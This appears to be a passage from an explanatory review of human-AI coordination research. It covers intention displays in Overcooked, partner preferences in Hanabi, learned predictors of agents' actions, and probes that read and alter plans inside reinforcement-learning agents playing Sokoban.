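The display made people feel more responsible in the games where the agent depended on them. It also seems to have made their sense of control more realistic. They felt more in control during more successful games and less so when the collaboration did not run smoothly. A realistic sense of control could help someone decide when to take over from a machine, but the experiment did not give people that choice. A display of intentions has the best chance of raising the score in games where the cooks depend on each other, but Berberian and colleagues report only ratings for those games.

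### Equal scores with a disliked partner

In the cooking game, people's trust rose but their scores did not improve. Experiments with the card game *Hanabi* show that people can also strongly prefer one partner over another when they score equally well with both. Two players build five piles of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Their score is the sum of the top cards, up to 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Each hint points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number, so good players have to work out why their partner gave that particular hint.

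In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to earn a higher reward. Its training was designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so the researchers expected it to score higher and be more popular.

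The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but in the final comparison people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. The only question without a clear preference was which agent demanded more mental effort. Some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One said of a hint, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

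The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play worse than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when they cannot interpret their partner's moves. The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

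With 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in score. The agents also differed in much more than predictability, so the study does not prove that people preferred SmartBot because they could predict it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) developed questionnaires to examine such impressions more closely. The researchers had 94 students play Hanabi with a person, with a rule-based agent whose strategy came from human play, and with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. They expected students to rate the person highest and the learned agent lowest, because people can form expectations about a humanlike strategy more easily. They report that the questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones.

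A larger experiment shows that people do not dislike learned agents as such. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents with 241 people, each of whom played with two. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to agents trained with a method that discourages private conventions and encourages acting on what the cards and hints reveal. The team's score correlated only weakly with these ratings (r = 0.35, or 0.20 excluding an agent that played at random), accounting for between 4% and 12% of the variation in them.

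Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. The researchers estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded cards that its information showed were playable would lower its rating by 9 points on a scale that runs to 35. Apart from the random player, no agent made this mistake more than about half a percent of the time in games with other agents, so the 9-point figure is an extrapolation. But people could also press a button to flag questionable moves. In 43% of the cases where they flagged a card the agent had played, the agent's information had already shown that the card could not be played.

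### A partner that stays out of the way

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how considerate an agent was of its partner but kept its basic planning method the same. A person and an agent caught moving targets worth different numbers of points for a shared team score. Each of the 287 participants played with two of five agents and then picked a favourite, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15.

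| Agent | What it does | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans its best route and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also keeps to the half of the field away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before starting a plan | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

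With few targets, the Ignorant agent's teams scored highest, closely followed by the Omit agent's. With many targets, the Omit agent's teams were slightly ahead, though not significantly. The Ignorant agent scored highest individually, but its human partners did worst.

People preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and they minded falling behind the agent more than being ahead of it. Neither their own score nor the agent's predicted which agent they would choose. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that often took a target people were already pursuing. One participant praised an agent that "didn't try to fight for them".

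These preferences had little to do with hidden intentions. A marker always showed which target each player was pursuing, and people rated their understanding of all five agents' intentions about the same. They disliked the Ignorant agent even though they could see what it was going to do. When targets were plentiful, people did tend to choose whichever of their two agents they felt they understood better. But the Omit agent, which used the same planner and marker as the Ignorant one, was about three times as popular because it took the person's intentions into account. The team lost few points, if any, when it did so.

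## A cooking game in which a second model predicts the AI's moves

The ONERA cook used a planning algorithm, so the researchers could show intentions from its plan on the screen. An agent trained by reinforcement learning often has no plan to show. Its policy chooses one action at a time, such as a step to the left, based on the current state of the kitchen. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a second neural network to forecast such an agent's actions. Other researchers have read plans from an agent's internal computations, but this predictor needs only recordings of the agent's past games, so it could work even if the agent's owner keeps its inner workings secret.

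### Learning an agent's habits from recorded games

An agent may behave differently with a clumsy partner than with a skilled one, so the researchers recorded games with both. In some games, the agent played with a copy of itself. In others, it played with one of ten other trained agents, each saved at three stages of training, when it scored 35%, 70% and 100% of its best result. The researchers left out complete beginners because they expected human players to have some basic skill. They did not record people because it would have cost too much.

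The agent played with 31 partners, the thirty saved ones and the copy, in both starting positions. In each position, the partner always chose its most likely action in some games and chose partly at random in others. This gave 124 combinations, each played for five games of 800 steps, for a total of 496,000 recorded steps. A person would need almost 28 hours to play that many steps at the speed of the later experiment.

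The predictor is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes in the last ten steps of the game and gives a probability to each of six possible actions (moving in one of four directions, handling an object or waiting) for each of the agent's next three steps. Training reduced the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −∑<sub>*i*=1..3</sub> ∑<sub>*j*=1..6</sub> *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> log *ŷ*<sub>*ij*</sub>

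Here *ŷ*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the predicted probability of action *j* at step *i*, and *y*<sub>*ij*</sub> is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, so only the probabilities of the actions taken affect the loss. If the predictor gave three such actions probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50%, the loss would be −(ln 0.8 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.5), or about 1.43. A predictor that assigned equal probability to all six actions at each step would score 5.38, and a perfect one would score 0.

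The predictor forecasts each of the three actions separately, which is much easier than choosing among all 216 possible three-action sequences, but the combined forecast may be a sequence the agent is unlikely to follow. Suppose an agent at a junction goes up twice in 40% of cases, left twice in 35%, and left then down in 25%. The most likely first action is left (60%) and the most likely second action is up (40%), so the predictor would forecast left then up, a path this agent never takes.

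### Arrows on the kitchen floor

The game drew the three predicted actions as a trail of arrows and icons on the squares where it expected the agent to be. If the agent was holding an onion, two arrows to the right and one up might mean it was heading for the pot in the top left corner. Players still had to work out the agent's goal themselves. The game advanced five times a second, so the arrows covered only the next 0.6 seconds.

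The 87 participants, aged 18 to 55, formed three groups. One group saw the trained predictor's arrows, another saw random arrows without knowing they were random, and the third saw no arrows. Each participant played ten 80-second games, one with each of two agents in each of five kitchens. After the researchers removed about 1% of the games as clearly broken, 860 remained.

One of the agents had learned by self-play, practising only with copies of itself. It was skilled but took little account of its partner. The other had learned by fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with partners of varied skill so that it cooperates better with new partners.

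Scores differed between the display groups whether people played with the self-play agent (p = 0.004) or the co-play agent (p < 0.001). In four of the five kitchens, people who saw the trained predictor's arrows scored significantly higher than those who saw none. Random arrows did not help, so the benefit came from the information in the arrows. Wang and colleagues plot the average scores without giving the numbers, but their test statistics imply that the type of display accounted for only about 2% to 4% of the variation in ranked scores. Differences between kitchens and between players presumably account for much of the rest.

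| Kitchen | Actions predicted correctly, self-play agent | Actions predicted correctly, co-play agent | Higher scores with arrows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 82% | 87% | Yes |
| Double Rings | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | 66% | 77% | Yes |
| Matrix | 60% | 77% | Yes |
| Clear Division | 78% | 83% | No |

These percentages refer to single actions in games with people. If errors were independent, all three arrows would have been right between 22% and 65% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster. In seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, the predictor was less accurate with people than in test games with artificial partners. Wang and colleagues think this is because people behave in more varied ways than the partners in the recordings.

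The arrows helped in the Matrix kitchen, where they were 60% accurate, but not in Clear Division, where they were 83% accurate, so accuracy does not explain where they helped. A display saves time only if it improves on what the person would have guessed. Clear Division is large, and the work divides naturally between one cook who fills the pots at the top and another who serves the soup. Most teams settled into these roles, and the two cooks' paths hardly crossed. The self-play agent also did about as well there as the more cooperative one, which suggests that the kitchen required little coordination.

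Practice may also be part of the reason. Everyone played the kitchens in the same order, with Clear Division last. By then, people had played four games with each agent and may have learned its habits.

### Did the tests count the same people several times?

The p-values for the overall scores were calculated as if 430 different people had played the 430 games with each agent, although each person played up to five. Someone good at the game will tend to do well in all five, so these games contain less information than 430 games by different people would. A rough correction divides the test statistic by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of games per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's scores. With *m* = 5, if *ρ* were 0.3, the divisor would be 2.2, and the p-value would rise from 0.004 to about 0.09 for the self-play agent and from below 0.001 to about 0.03 for the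 co-play agent.

The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.3. Pooling the kitchens also makes it harder to detect a difference between the groups, because some kitchens yield more soup than others, which adds variation.

The comparisons within each kitchen are better evidence. Each person played only once with each agent in each kitchen, so these tests do not count anyone twice, and the researchers corrected them for the number of comparisons. The group with the trained predictor did no better in Clear Division, which makes it less likely that its higher scores came from happening to include better players. Better players would have scored higher there too, unless Clear Division was too easy to separate good players from bad ones.

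### Better foresight without greater satisfaction

After every game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could predict the agent's intentions. People with the trained predictor gave higher ratings than people with random arrows or no arrows, and ratings in those two groups did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues call this self-rating situation awareness, but it does not measure how accurately people predicted the agent's intentions.

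The analysis of the ratings has the same weakness as the overall analysis of the scores. It covers the four kitchens where the arrows helped and treats each person's ratings as independent of one another, although someone who gives a 5 after one game is likely to give a similar rating after the next, so the p-values are probably too low.

People with the trained predictor were no more satisfied with the agent than the other participants were, and their ratings of how efficient the cooperation was were not clearly higher than those of people without arrows. In the first ONERA experiment, by contrast, the display raised trust but not scores. So a designer who relied on questionnaires might have kept the ONERA display and rejected the arrows.

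### Why the arrows helped when the earlier display did not

| | First ONERA experiment | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 87 |
| Agent | Basic planning algorithm | Two agents trained by reinforcement learning |
| Information shown | Recipe, next step and next movement | Next three actions, as arrows |
| Source of the information | The agent's own plan | A separate predictor |
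| Game speed | 10 steps a second | 5 steps a second |
| Games per person | 50 games of 50 seconds | 10 games of 80 seconds |
| Scores | No detectable difference | Higher in four of five kitchens |

The ONERA researchers attributed their result to their weak agent, and both of Wang's agents may well have played better. But the arrows helped with both the self-play agent and the more cooperative one, so a display can be useful even when the agent is less cooperative.

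How far ahead the display showed the agent's moves probably mattered too. At ten steps a second, an agent's next movement lasts only a tenth of a second. In Glover and Dixon's button experiment, people needed about twice that long to respond to a key press they were waiting for. Six-tenths of a second of warning is enough to change direction. The ONERA display also showed the recipe and the next step, which reach further ahead, but a player can't tell from "fetch an onion" which way the agent will walk around the counter.

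The agent's route matters most where the cooks compete for space. Wang and colleagues chose several kitchens with narrow passages or more than one sensible route. In two similar situations they describe, the agent was carrying soup to the serving counter. The co-play agent took the upper route, while the self-play agent took the lower one even though the player was blocking it. A player new to the agent has little basis for guessing which route it will take. Le Guillou and colleagues proposed testing their display in games that require more coordination, which suggests that their own game did not require much.

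The kitchens used in research differ greatly in how much unfamiliar partners hinder each other. For *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by the same method and then paired them. In two of the standard kitchens, the agents scored about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In another kitchen, Coordination Ring, their average score fell from 214 points with a copy to 96 with another agent.

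Gessler and colleagues attribute much of this loss to agents failing in situations they had not met in training, even when their plans did not clash. Training the agents from a wider range of starting situations raised an agent's score with another agent in Coordination Ring to 198, still 71 points below its score with a copy of itself. They also report that trained agents sometimes stand still in a corner or keep picking up the same onion and putting it down. Wang's predictor can detect from the last ten steps that an agent is stuck. Some of the arrows' benefit may therefore have come from warning people that the agent was stuck, rather than from showing them sensible plans.

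The ONERA participants also played with their agent for about 42 minutes, while Wang's participants spent less than seven minutes with each of theirs. If a display helps mainly while a partner is new, an average over 50 games could hide an early gain. Showing both displays with the same agent in the same kitchens would distinguish between these explanations.

### How much the cooks depend on each other

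A display of intentions should help more when the task has higher interdependence. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured interdependence in *Overcooked* by counting how often one cook's action makes an action by the other possible. In their notation, an action *a*<sub>*j*</sub> by one cook supports a later action *a*<sub>*i*</sub> by the other if

add(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>) ⊆ pre(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>).

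The set add(*a*<sub>*j*</sub>) contains the facts that the earlier action makes true, and pre(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>) contains the facts that the later action requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, which allows the other to pick it up. The hand-over counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a soup that the team serves and the cooks have not merely passed it back and forth.

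The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot, to play with four kinds of trained agents, including one trained by fictitious co-play. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the two cooks must work together to make a soup. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make one alone, but passing onions across the central counter saves a long walk.

Each soup is worth 20 points, so the average scores imply about four constructive hand-overs per soup in Forced Coordination but only 0.4 to 0.9 in Counter Circuit. People in Counter Circuit did try to cooperate, often putting down an object that the agent could have picked up, but the agents ignored 70% to 98% of these offers, compared with about 40% in Forced Coordination.

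Teams with more constructive hand-overs scored higher in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81), while the correlation in Counter Circuit was weak (r = 0.19). The strong correlation results mostly from the kitchen's layout, because three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for every soup. The weak correlation is more informative because it means teams can score well in Counter Circuit while the cooks work almost separately. If people and agents rarely use each other's onions, knowing the agent's recipe has little effect on what a person should do next.

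Biswas and colleagues did not test the kitchens in which Wang's participants gained most from the arrows, and their measure would miss much of what happened there. Cooks can depend on each other for space as well as for ingredients. The formula covers this in principle, because stepping off a square frees it for the partner, but the measure counts only pairs of actions linked to an object that ends up in a served soup. Two cooks who spend the whole game getting out of each other's way would therefore score zero. The arrows helped only where the cooks' routes crossed, so a count of blocked paths would probably be a better guide to how much they help.

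The lower scores in the second ONERA experiment suggest that hand-overs are not always useful. Biswas and colleagues trained agents to make more constructive hand-overs by rewarding them for it, but this did not noticeably change the agents' scores.

### Training agents on steps that people recognise

Another approach is to make the agent itself easier to understand. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, developed the manager-and-worker design that Fernandes and Sardinha later used for their announcements. The manager picks steps that people would recognise, such as serving a soup. In training, the worker gains a point for completing its assigned step and loses a point for doing a different one. The manager earns 20 points for every soup.

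Separating the two roles discourages strange habits. An agent that learns everything at once may, for example, learn to hold an onion until its training partner stands on a particular square. The manager cannot learn this habit because it does not control individual movements, and the worker has no incentive to learn it because it gains nothing from what its partner does.

In two online studies, with 47 and 24 people, participants played with a manager-and-worker agent and with a standard agent that had trained with the same kind of partners. Participants were not shown the agents' intentions. Teams with the manager-and-worker agent scored at least 18% higher, and people rated it as more understandable, cooperative and intelligent. In the smaller study, people preferred it in 65% of comparisons. The reported p-value of 0.0000018 is far too low, because the test counts each choice twice, as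 a win for one agent and a loss for the other. With at most 120 choices, an ordinary test gives about 0.001, without adjusting for the fact that the same person made several choices.

It is unclear how much of the higher score came from people understanding the agent. The version in the smaller study also scored 18% higher than its standard counterpart when paired with a set of artificial partners, including one that acted at random and so could not have understood the agent. Much of the gain with people may therefore have come from the agent playing the game better. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also swapped two tiles in each kitchen and let the agents play with copies of themselves. The standard co-play agent's average score dropped to 9 points, while its manager-and-worker counterpart scored 127. An agent that keeps working after a small change is more useful to a partner, even if the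 partner can't predict its next step.

Steps with familiar names are easy to announce, but an announcement is only useful if the agent follows it, and the manager often does not. One participant who received written messages in Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment noticed that the agent said it "was going to do A and then did B or C". Spoken messages are harder to overlook, which may explain why people who heard the agent rated their bond with it at only 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for written messages and 4.7 for a silent agent.

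Wang's predictor learns from what an agent did, so it can account for frequent changes of course. Wang and colleagues suggest having it predict named steps instead of single moves, which would make its predictions easier to read. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) already predicts steps like these, for example how likely a cook is to be going for an onion. But the AI uses these predictions to adapt to its partner, and the partner does not see them.

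## A box-pushing puzzle in which plans are read from inside the agent

Wang's predictor learned an agent's habits from recordings of its games. A designer with access to the agent's internals can also look at what it computes before it acts. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger measured how much this helps prediction. They use the term "inner state" for these intermediate computations, such as simulated futures or neural network activations. A second neural network made the predictions, and no human teammate took part.

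The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there and can make the level unsolvable. A good player has to think several moves ahead. Levels often have more than one solution, so an observer can't predict an agent's moves just by solving the level.

### Which agents have a plan to read

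MuZero, the first of the four agents, searches for a plan before every move, using a procedure written by programmers. It simulates a sequence of moves in a world model it has learned and estimates how well the sequence would turn out. Each simulation is called a rollout, and more of the later rollouts go to sequences that look promising.

Thinker, which Chung, Anokhin and Krueger introduced in a paper of that name, also has a learned world model. It has extra actions for trying out moves in the model, and it learns through practice, rather than following a hand-written search procedure, which plans to try before making a real move.

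DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a neural network with a memory that runs several rounds of computation before each move. It has no world model or search procedure, but it behaves as if it plans, solving more levels when it has extra time before its first move. IMPALA's network turns the current board into a move. It also has no world model, and its behaviour shows no sign of planning.

Chung and colleagues trained each agent on 25 million moves and then recorded up to 50,000 more to train the predictor. They tested the predictor on levels that were not in its training data. The predictor always received the current board and the agent's current move. In one version, it also received the agent's inner state.

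| Agent | Inner state the predictor received | Gain in predicting the next five moves | Gain in predicting visits to a marked square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rollout it had visited most often | From 40% to 87% | Large |
| Thinker | All its rollouts | Similar to MuZero's | Large |
| DRC | The network's memory | Moderate | None |
| IMPALA | The last layer of its image-processing network | Small to moderate | None |

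### From 40% to 87%

A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. For MuZero, the predictor was correct 40% of the time when given only the board and current move, and 87% of the time when also given the plan. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%, or from one mistake in six moves to one in 36.

Sokoban has no random events, and the agents always took the move they rated highest, so the predictor's mistakes came mostly from limits on what it could work out rather than from chance. Given the plan, the predictor did not have to repeat MuZero's search. Its accuracy was still below 100%, probably in part because MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan.

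Chung and colleagues report the other agents' results in a plot and in words. Thinker's gain was similar to MuZero's, so a plan can be informative without coming from a hand-written search procedure. The researchers describe the gains for DRC and IMPALA as moderate in the paper, but describe IMPALA's as minimal in their slides. They offer two explanations for these smaller gains. The network may store a plan, or it may just store a tidier description of the board that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's gain suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the improvement, because IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

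The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. A person sharing a narrow kitchen with an agent has a similar question about the square in front of them. Because the agent usually misses the blue square, the researchers scored these predictions by F1, which combines precision (how many alarms were right) with recall (how many visits the predictor caught):

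F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the agent visits the square in 10 cases out of 100. A predictor that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is zero. One that predicts "yes" ten times and is right eight of those times has an F1 of 0.8.

The plans of MuZero and Thinker raised F1 considerably, but the inner states of DRC and IMPALA did not. The blue square had no effect on the agents' rewards, so these two networks did not need to track it. Designers can train an explicit world model to include such details even if they don't affect the reward. This could matter in joint work, since an agent that gets no reward for avoiding its partner may not represent where the partner is.

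### Letting a copy of the agent play ahead

The second method simulates the agent's behavior instead of reading its inner state. The researchers trained a separate world model, let a copy of the agent play five moves in it, and passed the result to the predictor. They compare reading the inner state to recording an animal's brain activity, and simulation to putting the animal in a virtual world and watching what it does.

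Simulation worked very well for DRC and IMPALA because the simulator had learned the rules of Sokoban almost perfectly, so the copy behaved almost the same as the original. It predicted their next five moves and the blue square even better than inner states did for MuZero and Thinker. The researchers did not try simulation on MuZero and Thinker, whose inner states already contain rollouts, so this comparison is between different agents as well as different methods. But simulation also beat inner states when both methods predicted DRC or IMPALA.

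A perfect simulator is unrealistic for most tasks, so Chung and colleagues made the world model worse in three ways. They shrank it, randomly cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves, and displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. The simulator always predicted a single outcome, so it could not allow for random cancellations. The chance that five moves in a row go ahead is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 24%.

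In these conditions, accuracy on the next five moves generally fell further with simulation than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker. A copy of an agent in a faulty simulator soon meets boards unlike any in its training and may behave strangely. A planner whose model misjudges details of the board can still choose its usual moves, provided it ranks the moves correctly. For the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust, because a plan made in a faulty model can list the right moves but place the agent on the wrong squares.

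A human teammate would make simulation harder still, because the simulator would also have to predict the person. Some cooking agents already make such predictions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes an *Overcooked* agent that predicts the state of the kitchen one step ahead. The partner's position in that prediction shows what the agent expects the partner to do. The paper uses this to check whether the agent has learned to model its partner, not to inform the partner.

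### A plan inside a network without a planner

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's memory held a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that it does. They first guessed that a plan in Sokoban might consist of two facts about each square of the board. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

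They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's memory. For each square, a layer of the network stores 32 numbers, which form a vector *g*. The probe has one vector of weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub> for each of the five values and computes the score

*l*<sub>*k*</sub> = *w*<sub>*k*</sub> · *g*.

The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. As an invented example, suppose a layer stored only two numbers per square, *g* = (1, 0.5), and the weights were (1, 0) for "left" and (−0.5, 1) for "never". The scores would be 1 for "left" and 0 for "never", so the probe's answer would be "left", meaning that the agent is going to push a box left from this square.

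A probe for one square has only 160 weights, too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Similar probes trained on the board instead of the network's memory did far worse. The information must therefore come from computation the network has already done. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well barely improved it, so the network stores its predictions about a square at the matching place in its memory.

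The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. These plans often contain flaws, such as a missing arrow. They extend as far as the end of the level, while Chung's predictor covered five moves and Wang's covered three.

The plans also change while the agent computes. It extends several paths at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, it starts with an obvious route, finds it blocked and replaces it with a longer one. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves in 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes predicted its later behaviour increasingly well. A display that showed the plan immediately would therefore show people an unfinished version, but waiting would leave them less time to use it.

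### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network stores but never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the plan and watched whether the agent's behaviour changed. They added a probe's weights to the stored numbers:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

In the example with two numbers, adding the weights for "never" turns (1, 0.5) into (0.5, 1.5). The score for "left" falls to 0.5 and the score for "never" rises to 1.25, so the probe now predicts that the agent will not push a box from this square.

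The researchers designed levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. In one set, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other, it had to push a box to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added a vector for "never" to the agent's internal representation of squares along the short route, and a vector for the direction of the long route to that of one square. They then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tested random vectors of about the same size.

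| Layer of the network | Longer walk, probe's vectors | Longer walk, random vectors | Longer push, probe's vectors | Longer push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| Second | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| Third | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random vectors varied greatly between sets of vectors, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short way can steer the agent off it. These results show that changed behaviour alone does not prove that a probe has found a plan. But the probes' vectors worked much more often, and plans decoded from the altered network showed the agent intending to take the long way. Each set of 200 levels consisted of 25 designs in eight mirrored or rotated versions, so the levels were less varied than their number suggests.

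Bush and colleagues found further evidence by examining the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time to compute only once the probes could read its plans well.

The method depends on guessing the right concepts in advance. This was relatively easy in Sokoban, where the network's memory has the same grid as the board. The researchers also found evidence of planning in the game Mini PacMan and in another type of network, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan. To read a trained cooking agent's plans, a designer would have to find out whether its network stores facts such as "I will go round the counter on the left", and some agents may not store any.

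### What watching an agent cannot settle

After enough practice with an agent, people might not need to see its plans. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how well an agent's past behaviour can predict its actions when the situation changes. They generously assumed that the agent always chooses the best action according to its world model, that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the familiar situation, and that the observer has unlimited records of what it did there and how well each action turned out.

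Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and has learned exactly how well each works. The system now has to treat people who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues constructed two world models that match on everything anyone could have observed before the second drug was introduced but differ on what happens afterwards.

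| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A. No record of past treatments can show which model the system has.

Evidence is missing for the patients whose blood pressure would not have been good without the drug. In the example, 40% of patients already had the better blood pressure. All of them did well with B but only half did well with A, so this group adds 20 percentage points to B's overall advantage. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how patients do on either treatment at the better blood pressure, so this group could add anything from −60 to +60 points. B's total advantage therefore lies between −40 and +80 points. Since this range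 includes zero, an observer can't rule out either choice.

In general, let *p* be the share of past cases that already matched the new condition, and let *a* be the advantage of one action over another within those cases, as a share of all cases. If the agent has no further information about the individual case and its choice does not affect the condition, an observer can rule out the inferior action only if

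*a* > 1 − *p*.

The advantage *a* can't be larger than *p*, so the observer can rule something out only if more than half of past cases matched the new condition. If 90% of the patients already had good blood pressure and B's advantage were still 20 points, the inequality would hold (0.2 > 0.1), and the observer could be sure the system would not choose A.

Observing the agent in several settings can narrow the range, because each setting excludes some world models. Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the agent's beliefs may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, B's worst case falls from −40 to −55 points. If the agent learns that some part of its environment has changed and the observer does not know how, the observer cannot rule out any action.

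These are limits on certainty, so they do not measure how often a sensible guess would be wrong. A real agent is unlikely to have the one world model that would surprise its partner most. But small changes can still lead to surprises. The standard cooking agent's score collapsed when researchers swapped two tiles, and nothing in its earlier games had suggested that it would.

A plan read from inside the agent has an advantage here because the agent makes it in the new situation. Bush and colleagues show examples in which their probes still decoded sensible plans on boards with extra boxes, or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play, but they did not measure how reliable the probes were in these cases. A probe also learns from past behaviour, so it too could fail when the situation changes.

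### Showing people the kitchen the agent expected

World models can also help people understand a failure afterwards. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of this kind on 70 people. The agent had to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world with odd ingredients, such as lava or milk straight from a cow. The researchers changed something in the kitchen before each recording, and the agent failed or took a needlessly long route.

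An ordinary world model can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but not why the agent didn't do so. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same experience in reverse. Given an action and the resulting state, this model generates a picture of the preceding state. If a person expected the agent to use the stove, the picture shows what the kitchen would have had to look like for the agent to use it.

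All participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Everyone then picked an object and a description of what had happened to it, each from a list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
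|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant for each change on its own. People with the pictures also reported more trust (p ≈ 0.034), more satisfaction and less mental effort. They took about as long as the others (3.55 minutes per failure compared with 3.68), although they had twice as many images to look at.

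The pictures may have helped more in this task than they would elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that any change would confuse it. The reverse model learned from the same kitchen, so its pictures would tend to show the kitchen as it was before the change. Participants could find the answer by comparing two images, without learning anything about how the agent makes decisions. A comparison group given an ordinary photograph of the original kitchen would have shown how much the reverse model added.

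The pictures explained an action the agent had already taken. Nobody had to predict the agent's next move or work with it. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use such explanations to rearrange a room so that the agent does what they want, but they did not test this. Three and a half minutes per failure would be acceptable for someone repairing a robot but too long for someone cooking beside it.

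### The missing human teammate

A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which people worked with an agent while seeing a plan decoded from its inner state. The closest is the cooking experiment by Wang and colleagues, but its arrows came from a separate model.

The jump from 40% to 87% therefore does not measure how much a person would gain from seeing the plan. The 40% is the accuracy of a neural network that saw only the board and the agent's current move. A person who has played with the agent for an hour may do better or worse. To reach 87%, the network also received MuZero's plan as data, while a person would have to find the plan on a screen, understand it and change course before the agent moved. The agent also worked alone in Sokoban, so even a person who predicted its moves perfectly could not have used the predictions to coordinate with it.

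Two experiments cover parts of this gap. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking what it was doing. They read its planned actions one at a time, about nine per plan on average, and guessed its goal. When the program reported the most informative actions first, people guessed correctly 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. A teammate may therefore need only a small part of a decoded plan, which would shorten the reading time. But the robot's plan was available from the start, and the participants had no task of their own to carry out.

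In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people steered a robot arm in real time as it helped them sort objects and fill shelves. Some versions of the system gave visual or audio feedback on what it was doing. Only 12% of participants preferred a version without feedback in either task. However, the internal state that the system logged was its guess about what the user wanted, not a plan of its own.

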